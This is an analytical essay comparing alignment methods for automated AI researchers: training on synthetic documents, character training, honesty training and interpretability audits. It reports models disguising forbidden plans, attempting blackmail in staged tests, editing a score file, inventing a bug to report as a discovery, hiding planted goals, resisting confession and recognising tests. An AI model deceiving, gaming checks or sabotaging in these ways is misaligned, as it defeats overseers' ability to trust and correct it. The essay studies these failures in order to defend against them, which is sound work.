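Recent models score well on a test that pressures them to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced the test and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time on this test, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't show how much honesty training contributed.

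Opus 4.8, from May 2026, had perfect scores on two of the four honesty and diligence tests in its system card. One gives the model code that silently caps a value and has misleading names and documentation, then checks whether the model traces the real value or guesses. Anthropic's automated researchers also ran on Opus 4.8, and some of them tried to disguise forbidden plans. So a model can do very well on honesty tests and still try to deceive a reviewer when trying to maximise a score.

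The successor, Claude Opus 5, shows a different weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a surprising number of cases in which it confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, though it was more accurate overall. Confident answers that hide doubt could be as harmful as lies in a research assistant, because the supervisor would not know the model was unsure.

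### Does inventing a good record conflict with honesty?

A magazine profile written for midtraining may report that Claude told a user about a mistake, when neither the user nor the mistake existed. If the developer then asks the model to be scrupulously honest about itself, the developer is setting a standard that its own documents don't meet. A capable model may realize this, which could give it a reason to distrust other things the developer tells it.

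The documents could give the model false beliefs about itself. Honesty training teaches a model to say what it believes, so a model trained on thousands of articles stating that it never hides failed runs might sincerely deny hiding one. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so this denial would count as honest.

There are signs that this could happen. In Baines and colleagues' shipping world, a model kept endorsing the charter after it had started choosing profit, and Gemini could list its good traits before it reliably showed them. Anthropic's hidden-goal model shows more directly that documents can plant a fiction. Anthropic trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases in automated graders, and it learned to act on them. In Anthropic's interviews with Opus 5, the model's most frequent concern was the integrity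 of its self-reports.

A defender of the documents can reply that they become true if the training works. When the developer writes that Claude admits its mistakes, that may be false of the model being trained on the sentence, but the training helps produce a model that does admit them. The developer doesn't need to hide the procedure, because a model that has learned that this kind of training usually works has some reason to believe the description, and believing it helps make it accurate.

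This is a good reply for broad traits and for training that works completely. It doesn't cover invented events, which remain false however well the model turns out. It is also weak when training only partly works. Kutasov and colleagues' larger set of documents reduced blackmail to 19% of test runs, so a document saying that Claude doesn't blackmail people would still be wrong about those runs. The developer has to measure the behaviour to know which descriptions have come true.

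A developer could avoid much of the conflict by writing documents about what it wants the model to be like, as Kutasov and colleagues sometimes did, and by presenting invented events as fiction. It could also include accounts of the model failing and reporting the failure. These documents might shape behaviour less strongly, but they wouldn't teach the model to deny its failures. Stories about other AIs, like those of Tice and colleagues, contain no claims about the model's own record.

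Honesty training has a smaller version of the same problem, since self-report fine-tuning teaches a model to give false answers before teaching it to admit them. Li, Phuong and Tan found that fine-tuning only a separate copy, then asking it about the original model's work, avoids the side effects on the original. The copy detected hidden aims nearly as well but recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with a cover story.

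### Choosing between them

No published study compares data interventions and honesty training on the same model, so any ranking has to rely on different tests with different starting points.

Honesty training takes less compute than data interventions and is quicker to try. If each of the 770 conversations contains about 60 tokens, which is a guess, three passes would take under two minutes on one H100 for a model with 50 billion active parameters. A researcher can test the result the same day. Access is also easier. Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's public service. Confessions take more compute because the model has to write extra reports and a judge has to score them, but a developer can add them to reinforcement learning that it would run anyway.

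Of the five failures, honesty training directly addresses misreported results, and it could expose gaming or unauthorised actions that the agent is willing to admit. It can help with poor judgement only when the agent has doubts, because an agent that sincerely believes a bad argument doesn't know there is a problem to report. Training on documents has better evidence than honesty training for preventing blackmail and sabotage in staged tests.

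Honesty training has produced a larger measured reduction in lying than training on documents has on any realistic deception test. It raised honesty from 27% to 65% in unfamiliar settings, which is substantial, although Wang and colleagues chose settings in which the models lied a lot. Honesty training also has somewhat better evidence on long tasks, because Li, Phuong and Tan questioned agents after 20 to 150 turns. But an agent that works for days may lose track of what it did, and there is no evidence for either method on tasks that long.

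Like character training, confessions last through later training better than documents do, because the developer can keep rewarding them during the same reinforcement learning that teaches the model to cheat. It is less clear that the fine-tuning methods would last, since Wang and colleagues applied theirs at the end of training and didn't follow it with more reinforcement learning.

Honest reports also make an agent's work easier to check by giving people a list of suspect experiments, which a data intervention doesn't provide. In the earlier example, 240 of 10,000 experiments involved cheating. If a reviewer like the one Dietz and colleagues built were as accurate on this work as in their test, it would flag about 690 experiments, including 232 of the 240. Two-thirds of the flagged experiments would not involve cheating, but people could check 690 experiments against the logs much more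 easily than 10,000.

The 9,300 experiments without a flag would be harder to judge. They would include about eight cases of cheating if the reviewer missed cases at random, but an agent sabotaging safety research would try to avoid being flagged. To rule out such sabotage, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

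## How do data interventions compare with interpretability audits?

An interpretability audit can supply some of that evidence. Investigators study a model's behaviour and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Unlike a data intervention, an audit doesn't change the model. It gives the developer a reason to trust the model, retrain it or withhold it, so its value depends on how often it finds real problems, how often it raises false alarms, and what the developer does next.

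### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a model has a hidden aim with probability p. An audit would find the aim with probability d, and would raise a false alarm about an innocent model with probability f. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim falls to

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that p and f are both 10%.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit | Chance of a hidden aim after an alarm |
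|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.5% | 14% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |

Passing the weakest audit provides almost no evidence that a model is aligned. Even with the strongest audit, if a developer withheld every flagged model, half of the withheld models would be aligned.

Developers would do better to treat an alarm as a lead to investigate. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) argue in *AuditBench* that checking a hypothesis about a model is easy compared with thinking of the right one. A developer could therefore run many weak audits and check each alarm. Ten independent runs with a 15% detection rate would find a hidden aim 80% of the time, but they would also raise at least one false alarm for about 65% of models without one. Repeated runs of one auditing agent will tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller.

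A data intervention lowers p instead. If documents about well-behaved AIs cut p from 10% to 5%, they would leave slightly less risk than a clean audit with a 50% detection rate, and doing both would leave a risk of under 3%. But the developer can't observe p, and would need something like an audit to find out whether the documents had lowered it.

### Finding planted secrets

Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting a secret in a model and counting how many auditors find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to please automated graders. It had learned about the graders' supposed biases from documents about a fictitious Oxford paper. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the secret, and three found it.

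That score is encouraging, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that success at this task in earlier work depended on having the training data. The interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training documents. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game in which testers who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

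People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench for automated auditors. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety. Each copy learned its behaviour from either 40,000 synthetic documents or chat transcripts. The team then trained the copies not to confess, using a milder method that only showed them evasive answers or a stricter one that also penalised confessions.

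An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, then made ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, none of which examined the model's internals, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts that made the target continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer whose opening words the helper chose.

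Tools that did use the model's internals helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from transcripts, and after the stricter training they lowered success by 3 to 4 points. One tool, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3% because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued the false leads.

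Auditing agents also failed to use good evidence. One of the hidden behaviours is writing code that passes only the given tests and presenting it as a complete solution, a kind of cheating that a research agent might well attempt. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, revealed features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The auditing agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

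These success rates only approximate the detection rate in the formula. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour and the agent knew it, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak auditor by current standards, so a stronger one might detect more. On the other hand, AuditBench used narrow fine-tuning to plant the behaviours, and an aim that emerges during ordinary training may be harder to find.

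### Turning activations into words

Two newer tools from Anthropic describe activations in words. One of them, the natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, V, turns an activation h into a short text, and the second, R, estimates h from the text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖², so a text scores well if it contains the information R needs to reconstruct h.

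Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to an agent and had it audit the grader-pleasing model without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, agents succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. To succeed, an agent had to not only list the model's odd habits but also show that the model knew they exploited flaws in graders.

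Agents without the new tool did well when they could search only the pretraining data. They often looked up "reward model", the usual name for an automated grader, and found the fictitious paper almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from post-training and mostly searched that data. A developer that adds documents to midtraining should therefore tell its auditors about them.

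*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the second tool, the Jacobian lens. It links each token in the model's vocabulary to a pattern of activation that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers find these patterns by measuring how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens gives a ranked list of words when applied to a new activation.

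For the grader-pleasing model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when someone asked "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a version without the hidden goal. But the researchers already knew which two words to count, while a blind auditor would have to pick them out of a list of mostly ordinary words.

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a model that Anthropic had trained on documents about cheating at coding tasks, then on the tasks themselves, and finally for safety. After the document stage, before any reinforcement learning, the lens already showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" prominently at the start of answers to routine coding requests that did not suggest deception. The coding stage strengthened this signal and the safety stage weakened it.

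A developer could use the lens in the same way to check a data intervention before paying for reinforcement learning. The results would need careful reading, because in many of Tice and colleagues' good examples, an AI considers deceiving someone and decides against it. Training on these examples might make "deceive" more prominent in the model even as it improved the model.

### What internal tools add in practice

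Anthropic used both tools to study Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario from the pre-release audit, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for, then decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. Gurnee and colleagues found "panic" in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" before it had written any word about deception.

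A careful reader of the logs could have caught both incidents without looking inside the model. The internal evidence can help show whether the model knew what it was doing, which is hard to tell from a log. A supervisor who finds an invented number might then be able to tell whether the agent lost track of its work or meant to deceive.

But this evidence can be ambiguous. Testers gave Opus 4.6 a tool rigged to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's texts referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. In what appears to be the same scenario, the Jacobian lens produced the word "hiding" before the tool returned the wrong result. Gurnee and colleagues attributed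 this to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

The autoencoder's texts also often contain false claims about the passage the model is reading, and further training did not make these rarer. An auditor can check such claims against the passage, but has no similar way to check a claim about the model's intentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them by other methods.

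Interpretability tools have been more clearly useful for tracing a fault to its source. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts suggested that, well before replying, the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

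Anthropic's recent system cards also draw on evidence from the models' internals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. In July, Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in Claude Opus 5 compared with Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. By September, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 referred to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty", which came from disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations rather than from a new audit finding.

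### Better values or better test recognition?

OpenAI worries that documents might teach models to recognise tests instead of making them better behaved. This is hard to settle with more behavioural tests, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the next. Tools that examine a model's internals can help, because a model may represent that it is in a test even when its output doesn't mention this.

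Unspoken test recognition seems to be common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations and found signs of test recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. Anthropic gives rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations on its website. These figures are mainly useful for comparing settings. On the blackmail test, the tool detected recognition less often than the model stated it, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer.

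Gurnee and colleagues showed that recognising a test can affect how a model behaves in it. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the blackmail scenario 180 times, and it never attempted blackmail. They then suppressed the activation patterns for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. Suppressing so many patterns may have disturbed its judgement in other ways, and it still usually refused on ethical grounds. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and its avoidance of blackmail in the original runs seems to have depended partly on recognising the test.

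The same procedure would work on a data intervention. Let m₀ be the misbehaviour rate of a model without the documents and m₁ the rate with them. The researchers would then suppress test recognition in both models and measure the rates again, as m₀′ and m₁′. The share of the improvement that survives is

(m₀′ − m₁′) / (m₀ − m₁)

Kutasov and colleagues' larger set of documents cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. No published study of data interventions has measured how such rates change when the model's recognition of the test is suppressed, so the rates after suppression given here are invented. If suppression raised the rates to 68% without the documents and 30% with them, 83% of the improvement would remain, and most of it would not depend on the model recognising the test. If suppression raised them to 68% and 60%, only 17% would remain.

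Testing whether interpretability audits can detect data interventions would require models that differ only in their training documents. Tice and colleagues have published four such models, and the one trained on unfiltered text could serve as a control. Auditors could try to identify which documents each model was trained on without being told, and researchers could count false alarms as well as successes. However, these models are too weak for agentic scenarios and may barely represent the concept of a test. OpenAI's three copies would be better, but auditors would need OpenAI's permission to study them. Geodesic could make a similar set from Nemotron 3 Super.

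Gurnee and colleagues did a related check on another kind of training. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state relevant principles from the constitution when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" became prominent in the lens. Suppressing the patterns that the training added removed most of the improvement. A similar result for training on documents would be good evidence that the model was using the values the documents describe.

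### Cost and access

For a 27-billion-parameter model, the reinforcement learning stage of the autoencoder's training took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, which is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,000 at the price assumed above. The autoencoder is slow to use because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor would have to choose which parts of the transcript to examine for a research agent that has worked for days.

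Specialists' time probably costs more. If four researchers spent three weeks auditing a model, their time would cost $120,000 at the rate assumed above of $10,000 per researcher per week. A developer can reuse much of its document pipeline, but each new model needs a new audit. Agents will presumably reduce the cost of both.

The best AuditBench tools don't require access to a model's weights, but they do require control over the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. The Jacobian lens and the autoencoder need the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open models unless a developer gives them access. Outsiders can still improve the methods, since AuditBench's models and the code for both of Anthropic's tools are public.

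More outside evaluators may soon work inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. To judge a data intervention, these evaluators would need the documents it used, checkpoints from before and after training on them, and a copy of the model that had the same later training but was not trained on the documents. With only the finished model, they could not tell what the documents had changed.

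### Relying on an audited researcher

Audits could help most with deliberate sabotage. They can also provide evidence about score-gaming and misreporting, as in the case of the edited score file. Data interventions, when they work, prevent misconduct that an audit could only discover. Neither approach does much about honest but poor judgement.

The benefits of the two approaches are hard to compare. Training on documents has cut blackmail by models by more than half in staged tests. The best automated audits find a planted behaviour somewhat more than half the time when the auditor is told there is one. Their detection rate for hidden behaviours that nobody planted is unknown, as is their false-alarm rate.

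An audit's result applies only to the version of the model examined, and further training can make it out of date. A developer would then have to repeat the audit, whereas developers hope the effect of pretraining documents will last. A developer that simply trains away whatever an audit finds might also accidentally make its model harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues did this deliberately by training their models not to confess.

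There is little evidence on how well either audits or documents work for long research tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues tested the model trained to cheat at coding, the lens gave no signal on prompts that weren't about code. An audit based on short chats could therefore miss a problem that appears only during research.

Audits have a clear advantage in verification, but they are less independent when all the models involved come from one company. In the experiment with the autoencoder, one Claude model investigated another, a third graded the report, and the tool consisted of two more copies of the model under investigation. The researchers checked the grader against their own judgement of 22 reports, but models from one family may still share blind spots. An outside evaluator with a different auditing model and access to the weights could better check both the model and the documents it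 was trained on.

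## Which approach should get the next unit of effort, and from whom?

No approach does best on all five tests, and each is strongest against different failures. Someone deciding how to spend another month of work has to compare them anyway. A simple formula at least shows which guesses the answer depends on:

value per unit of cost = p × r × t × a / c

Here p is the chance that the failure is present in a research agent, r is the share of it that the method removes in tests, t is the chance that this effect carries over to real research work, and a is the chance that a developer applies the method. The cost, c, is in researcher-weeks because staff time costs more than computing power for all four approaches, except in full-scale tests.

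### A rough ranking

Deliberate sabotage of safety research is a fair place to start, because documents have done well in staged tests of it. I assume a 10% chance that an early automated researcher would attempt it. This figure is a guess, but it doesn't affect the order of the four approaches because it is the same for all of them. Honesty training and audits don't prevent sabotage, so for them "removed" means that someone finds out in time to act.

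The scores in the last column are the reduction in sabotage risk per researcher-week, in hundredths of a percentage point. They use the midpoint of each range.

| Approach | Share removed (r) | Chance of transfer (t) | Chance of use (a) | Researcher-weeks (c) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data interventions | 20–70% (evidence) | 5–35% (guess) | 30–90% (guess) | 10–30 (guess) | 2.7 |
| Character training | 30–90% (evidence) | 10–50% (guess) | 90–100% (evidence) | 4–12 (guess) | 21 |
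| Honesty training | 10–40% (evidence) | 10–50% (guess) | 50–90% (guess) | 4–12 (guess) | 6.6 |
| Interpretability audits | 10–60% (evidence) | 10–40% (guess) | 50–90% (guess) | 6–18 (guess) | 5.1 |

The evidence for the share removed comes from staged tests and planted secrets. For documents, the low end comes from Qwen3 and the high end from Anthropic's blackmail test. The range for character training runs from its weak effect on Qwen2.5 to its strong effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The range for honesty training comes from the Claude model with a hidden goal. For audits, the low end is the autoencoder's success rate and the high end is the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench.

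Character training scores highest by a wide margin, but the scores are much less precise than they look. The score for documents ranges from 0.1, if every entry in their row takes its least favourable value, to 22, if every entry takes its most favourable. The other approaches have similarly wide ranges, and each overlaps with that of documents.

Documents rank last because of the effort they require. For a developer building its first pipeline, they would rank last even with a 35% chance of transfer. A developer that already has a pipeline might need only four researcher-weeks to write and test another set. In that case, documents still rank last if the chance of transfer is 5%, with a score of 3.4, but they rank second at 20%, with a score of 14, and first at 35%, with a score of 24. The order for a developer like Anthropic therefore depends mainly on the chance of transfer, which nobody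 has measured.

This comparison is a little unfair because it changes the chance of transfer only for documents. If documents about good conduct affect how a model behaves on long research tasks, conversations about good conduct probably do too. Documents would come first only if their effects transferred at least about as well as those of conversations.

Results from the toy shipping world of Baines and colleagues are mostly discouraging about transfer. A few profit-favouring examples cut charter-following to 13% in the model trained on the charter. In the reverse experiment, where the documents favoured profit and 2% of the examples favoured the charter, profit-seeking fell only from 92% to 46%. The charter motive, which a developer would want to keep, was therefore easier to dislodge, at least in this pair of runs. Both motives also weakened when 10% of the examples favoured the charter,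 10% favoured profit and the rest fit either. A research agent's training is likely to be similarly mixed, with some tasks rewarding care and others rewarding shortcuts.

More encouragingly, Anthropic's models gained an advantage from constitution documents and good chat data, and kept it through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness. The 5–35% guess is meant to allow for both results.

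The ranking of approaches also depends on the failure. Current agents almost certainly misreport some results, so p is close to 100% for misreporting. Honesty training removed about half of the lies in Wang and colleagues' tests, so it scores about 130. If documents removed 10% of the lies, they would score 6. The 10% is a guess, and perhaps a generous one given OpenAI's results.

The formula doesn't include how bad each failure is. By these numbers, a week spent on honesty training to prevent misreporting is worth about six times as much as a week spent on character training to prevent sabotage. Anyone who thinks sabotage is more than six times as bad as misreporting should prefer the character training. That view seems reasonable, since people can often correct a misreported result but may never discover successful sabotage.

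### Average and marginal value

The table estimates something close to average value, which is a method's total benefit divided by its total cost. Someone choosing what to do next needs the marginal value, which is what the next piece of work would add and can be low even for an excellent method.

Character training may have diminishing returns. Kutasov and colleagues' improved answers to test-like scenarios cut Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour by 19 percentage points, and a larger set of the same kind cut it by only another 2. If a second round of character training takes as much effort as the first and achieves about a tenth as much, its score falls from 21 to about 2, which puts it last.

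Documents also help less once the conversations are good. Beyond what fine-tuning on conversations achieved, they removed another two-thirds of Qwen2.5's original rate of misbehaviour, but only another 6% of Qwen3's. For a developer that already has a pipeline, those shares give scores of 20 and 1.8. A developer with good character training is presumably closer to the Qwen3 case. Such a developer may be right to keep using documents, since each use costs little, without assigning anyone new to improve them.

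An unproven method may be worth testing even when it isn't yet worth adopting. Suppose a full programme of document training would take 60 researcher-weeks and would be worth 200 weeks of other safety work if its effect transferred. With a 20% chance of transfer, the expected benefit is 40 weeks, which is less than the 60 required, so the developer shouldn't start the programme. But a conclusive test would let the developer go ahead only if the effect transferred, for an expected gain of 0.2 × (200 − 60) = 28 weeks, so it would be worth spending up to 28 weeks on the test.

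If the chance of transfer were 90%, the same test would be worth only 6 weeks, because the developer should almost certainly go ahead anyway. Real tests are less conclusive and so worth less, but experiments should still be worth most when their results could change what a developer does.

The value of extra effort also depends on what companies would do anyway. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, considers how people could safely hand over nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to AI systems. Greenblatt expects companies to succeed in getting models to follow instructions and a written spec on fairly short tasks that people can check, because failures there make the product less useful.

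He doesn't expect commercial pressure to produce a robust solution to scheming. A model that hides its aims and waits can look as good to customers as an aligned one, and possibly better. Companies also have little short-term reason to improve a model's judgement on questions whose answers won't be known soon. If he is right, safety teams should leave much of everyday character training to product teams and work on misconduct that customers wouldn't notice.

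### Published views on priority

Tice and colleagues recommend that developers pretrain for alignment as well as capabilities, to complement post-training. Minder and colleagues also hope that values learned early will last. They add that pretraining covers a far broader range of contexts than post-training, so it has more chances to teach a model how its values apply. They also expect that building an assistant on a character the model already knows will be simpler and more robust than constructing one during post-training.

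Some advocates also argue for starting early because reinforcement learning might strengthen a persona that has its own aims and only pretends to be aligned. Once that persona could fake good behaviour well, further training might not remove it. Pretraining gives the model feedback on every token before any one persona has become dominant, so good examples at that stage could make the deceptive persona less likely to take hold. If this is right, pretraining documents would have a special advantage against sabotage, but the argument is untested. Supporters also suspect that the benefit would fade sooner in a more capable model, because it learns more from later training.

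One early result in favour of the method also failed to hold up. Tice and colleagues reported in a first draft that harmless fine-tuning pulled models back towards the tendencies, good or bad, that they had learned before post-training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used about a hundred times as much fine-tuning data, and they concluded that they had mostly been interpreting noise.

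OpenAI's researchers are hopeful about the general idea but not convinced by the version they tested. They suggest trying documents that teach the model its spec or demonstrate how to reason about whether an action complies with it. They also suggest testing whether inserting the documents earlier helps, and think the 340 million tokens they used may have been too few. In terms of the formula, they give the current documents a low chance of transfer but think research could raise it.

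Baines and colleagues are more sceptical. They don't think there is enough public evidence to say confidently that midtraining can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI. In their experiments, documents worked best alongside fine-tuning that already specified the desired behaviour, so they advise against relying on documents to make up for faults in post-training. They still want more research, and acknowledge that their methods may differ from those of frontier companies.

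The AI Futures Project expects later training to dominate, which would mean a low chance of transfer that falls with each generation. The group says that if it were more worried about bad stories, it would do more to support Alexander Turner's research on remedies, and it wouldn't criticise people for writing about misaligned AI. But it wants methods that reliably determine an AI's values, and hopes developers never have to depend on such details, which it compares to being locked in a self-driving car whose destination depends on the sum of everything people have written. This is a strong objection to relying on documents alone, but a weaker one to using them cheaply alongside other methods.

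Greenblatt's essay also discusses many ways to make AI systems fit to take over safety work. Redwood Research orders them roughly by how easy they are to implement, not by priority. The one closest to a data intervention is to start from a well-aligned model, then add capabilities while trying not to change its values. Greenblatt is unsure how much the starting point matters. It may matter less than separating the contexts in which a model learns new skills from those in which people use it.

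The essay mostly assumes that people have dealt with scheming in some other way, which removes one of the main reasons for choosing documents or audits. The first remedy it discusses for bad habits from reinforcement learning is better feedback, which is outside all four approaches but directly addresses the suspected cause of the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt also thinks asking a model about its own internal states could be very useful, but that it is unclear how to make its answers honest. He puts interpretability among the more ambitious proposals.

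In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith ranks kinds of alignment research by how easily people can evaluate them. He would first automate work that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and then use the results to help automate conceptual research, which is harder to check. He thinks there is a "real shot" at doing this safely, but that failure is also plausible.

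By this standard, all four approaches are good candidates for early automation. An agent can train a model on new documents or conversations, or try a new auditing tool, and get a score within hours or days. Automation would reduce the labour needed for all four, perhaps most for documents, because Google DeepMind took so long to write and check the data. The main constraint would then be the quality of developers' tests. An agent can quickly find documents that reduce blackmail, but this won't help much if blackmail tests are poor predictors of how a model behaves when doing research.

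Time may matter as much as cost. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough plan that Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen drafted for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months over its competitors. The company's two technical priorities would be to prevent catastrophes before it hands over control to its AI systems and to make those systems more suitable for the handover. The second includes making them better aligned and improving their safety work relative to their general abilities.

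A company in that position would probably not have time to wait for a new pretraining run, but it could still add documents to a recent base model. Because the plan emphasizes the quality of safety work and none of the four approaches has improved research judgement, there is also reason to spend some of the next unit of effort on something else.

### What a frontier developer should do

A frontier developer can use any method it chooses, so the chance of use is close to 100% and its ranking of the approaches depends on the other entries. It should probably start by fixing training tasks that reward cheating, because learning to cheat may undo the effects of all the training methods. Among the four approaches, honesty training during reinforcement learning looks like the best use of the next unit of effort. It addresses a failure that is clearly present, and only the developer can add it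 to the training run where the bad habits form.

Audits come next if the developer plans to rely on the agent's safety research, because good results on honesty tests don't rule out sabotage. A developer that already trains on documents should keep doing so, but measure what they add before making many more. A developer without a document pipeline should first try a few million tokens of conversations that contain good advice, and build the pipeline only if the agent still misbehaves in situations those conversations don't cover.

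### What an outside research group should do

For an outside group, the chance of use is the chance that a developer reads its results and acts on them. Character training ranks lower on this measure because developers already have plenty of character-training data and can quickly test new sets on their own models, so another open dataset may add little. Pretraining-data interventions rank higher because an outside group can study how likely they are to transfer, and a clear result would be useful to every developer.

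Baines and colleagues show that this is possible without a frontier developer's resources. They saved on post-training by using only about a tenth as many tokens as Ai2 used for OLMo 3. For reinforcement learning, they used a shortcut that they call grafting:

θ_graft = θ_chat + (θ_mid − θ_base)

Each θ is the full set of a model's parameters. The researchers train a base model on the documents, calculate how much each parameter changed, and add the changes to the public chat version of the same model. They get a capable assistant without having to reproduce the developer's post-training. But the effect of the documents is added after chat training, so the result may not show how well that effect survives chat training.

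A group with only a few processors should probably choose honesty training, which needs little data, or audits of AuditBench's public models.

Better tests would help with all four approaches. Redwood Research suggests that a large part of the difficulty may be working out how to test AI systems before trusting them with important work. One proposal is to vary the quality of supervision and the length of the tasks in training, then measure how well the model behaves on longer tasks that are harder to check. If good behaviour depends heavily on close supervision, developers shouldn't expect it to continue once the work becomes too hard for people to check. An outside group could begin with tasks that take hours and a deliberately weakened supervisor. This would provide some evidence about transfer, which is mostly guesswork in the table.

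### What a philanthropic funder should do

A funder can pay to compare methods instead of choosing one. Companies have little commercial reason to run or publish comparisons such as data interventions against honesty training on the same base model. Repeating the runs of the four main models in Tice and colleagues' study would also be a good use of a funder's money, because it would show how much of the difference between the models might be chance. A new group might find this work less appealing than inventing a method, so a funder may need to ask for it.

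Grants for data interventions should probably come in stages. The first would pay to test whether the benefit survives later training that rewards cheating, and the funder would pay for work on larger models only if some of it does. A funder could also favour teams whose results a developer has agreed to examine, since that developer is more likely to use them. A funder has little reason to pay for millions more stories, which a developer could generate cheaply itself.

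### What a government institute should do

A government institute should probably prioritize audits, because its independence makes its findings more valuable. A company's claim that its own documents or honesty training worked is weaker evidence than the same claim from investigators who had access to the model and no stake in the result. An institute may also be able to negotiate access that a small research group couldn't. Its findings can be useful even if no developer adopts a new method, since officials might use them to decide whether to rely on a model.

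Data interventions come second for an institute that controls computing power. The AI Security Institute already supports Geodesic with computing power, and similar support could let researchers test transfer on larger open models. An institute has the least to add in character training, where developers have more data and can test their ideas faster. If an institute can't access developers' base models or internal activations, it should put more effort into tests on open models.
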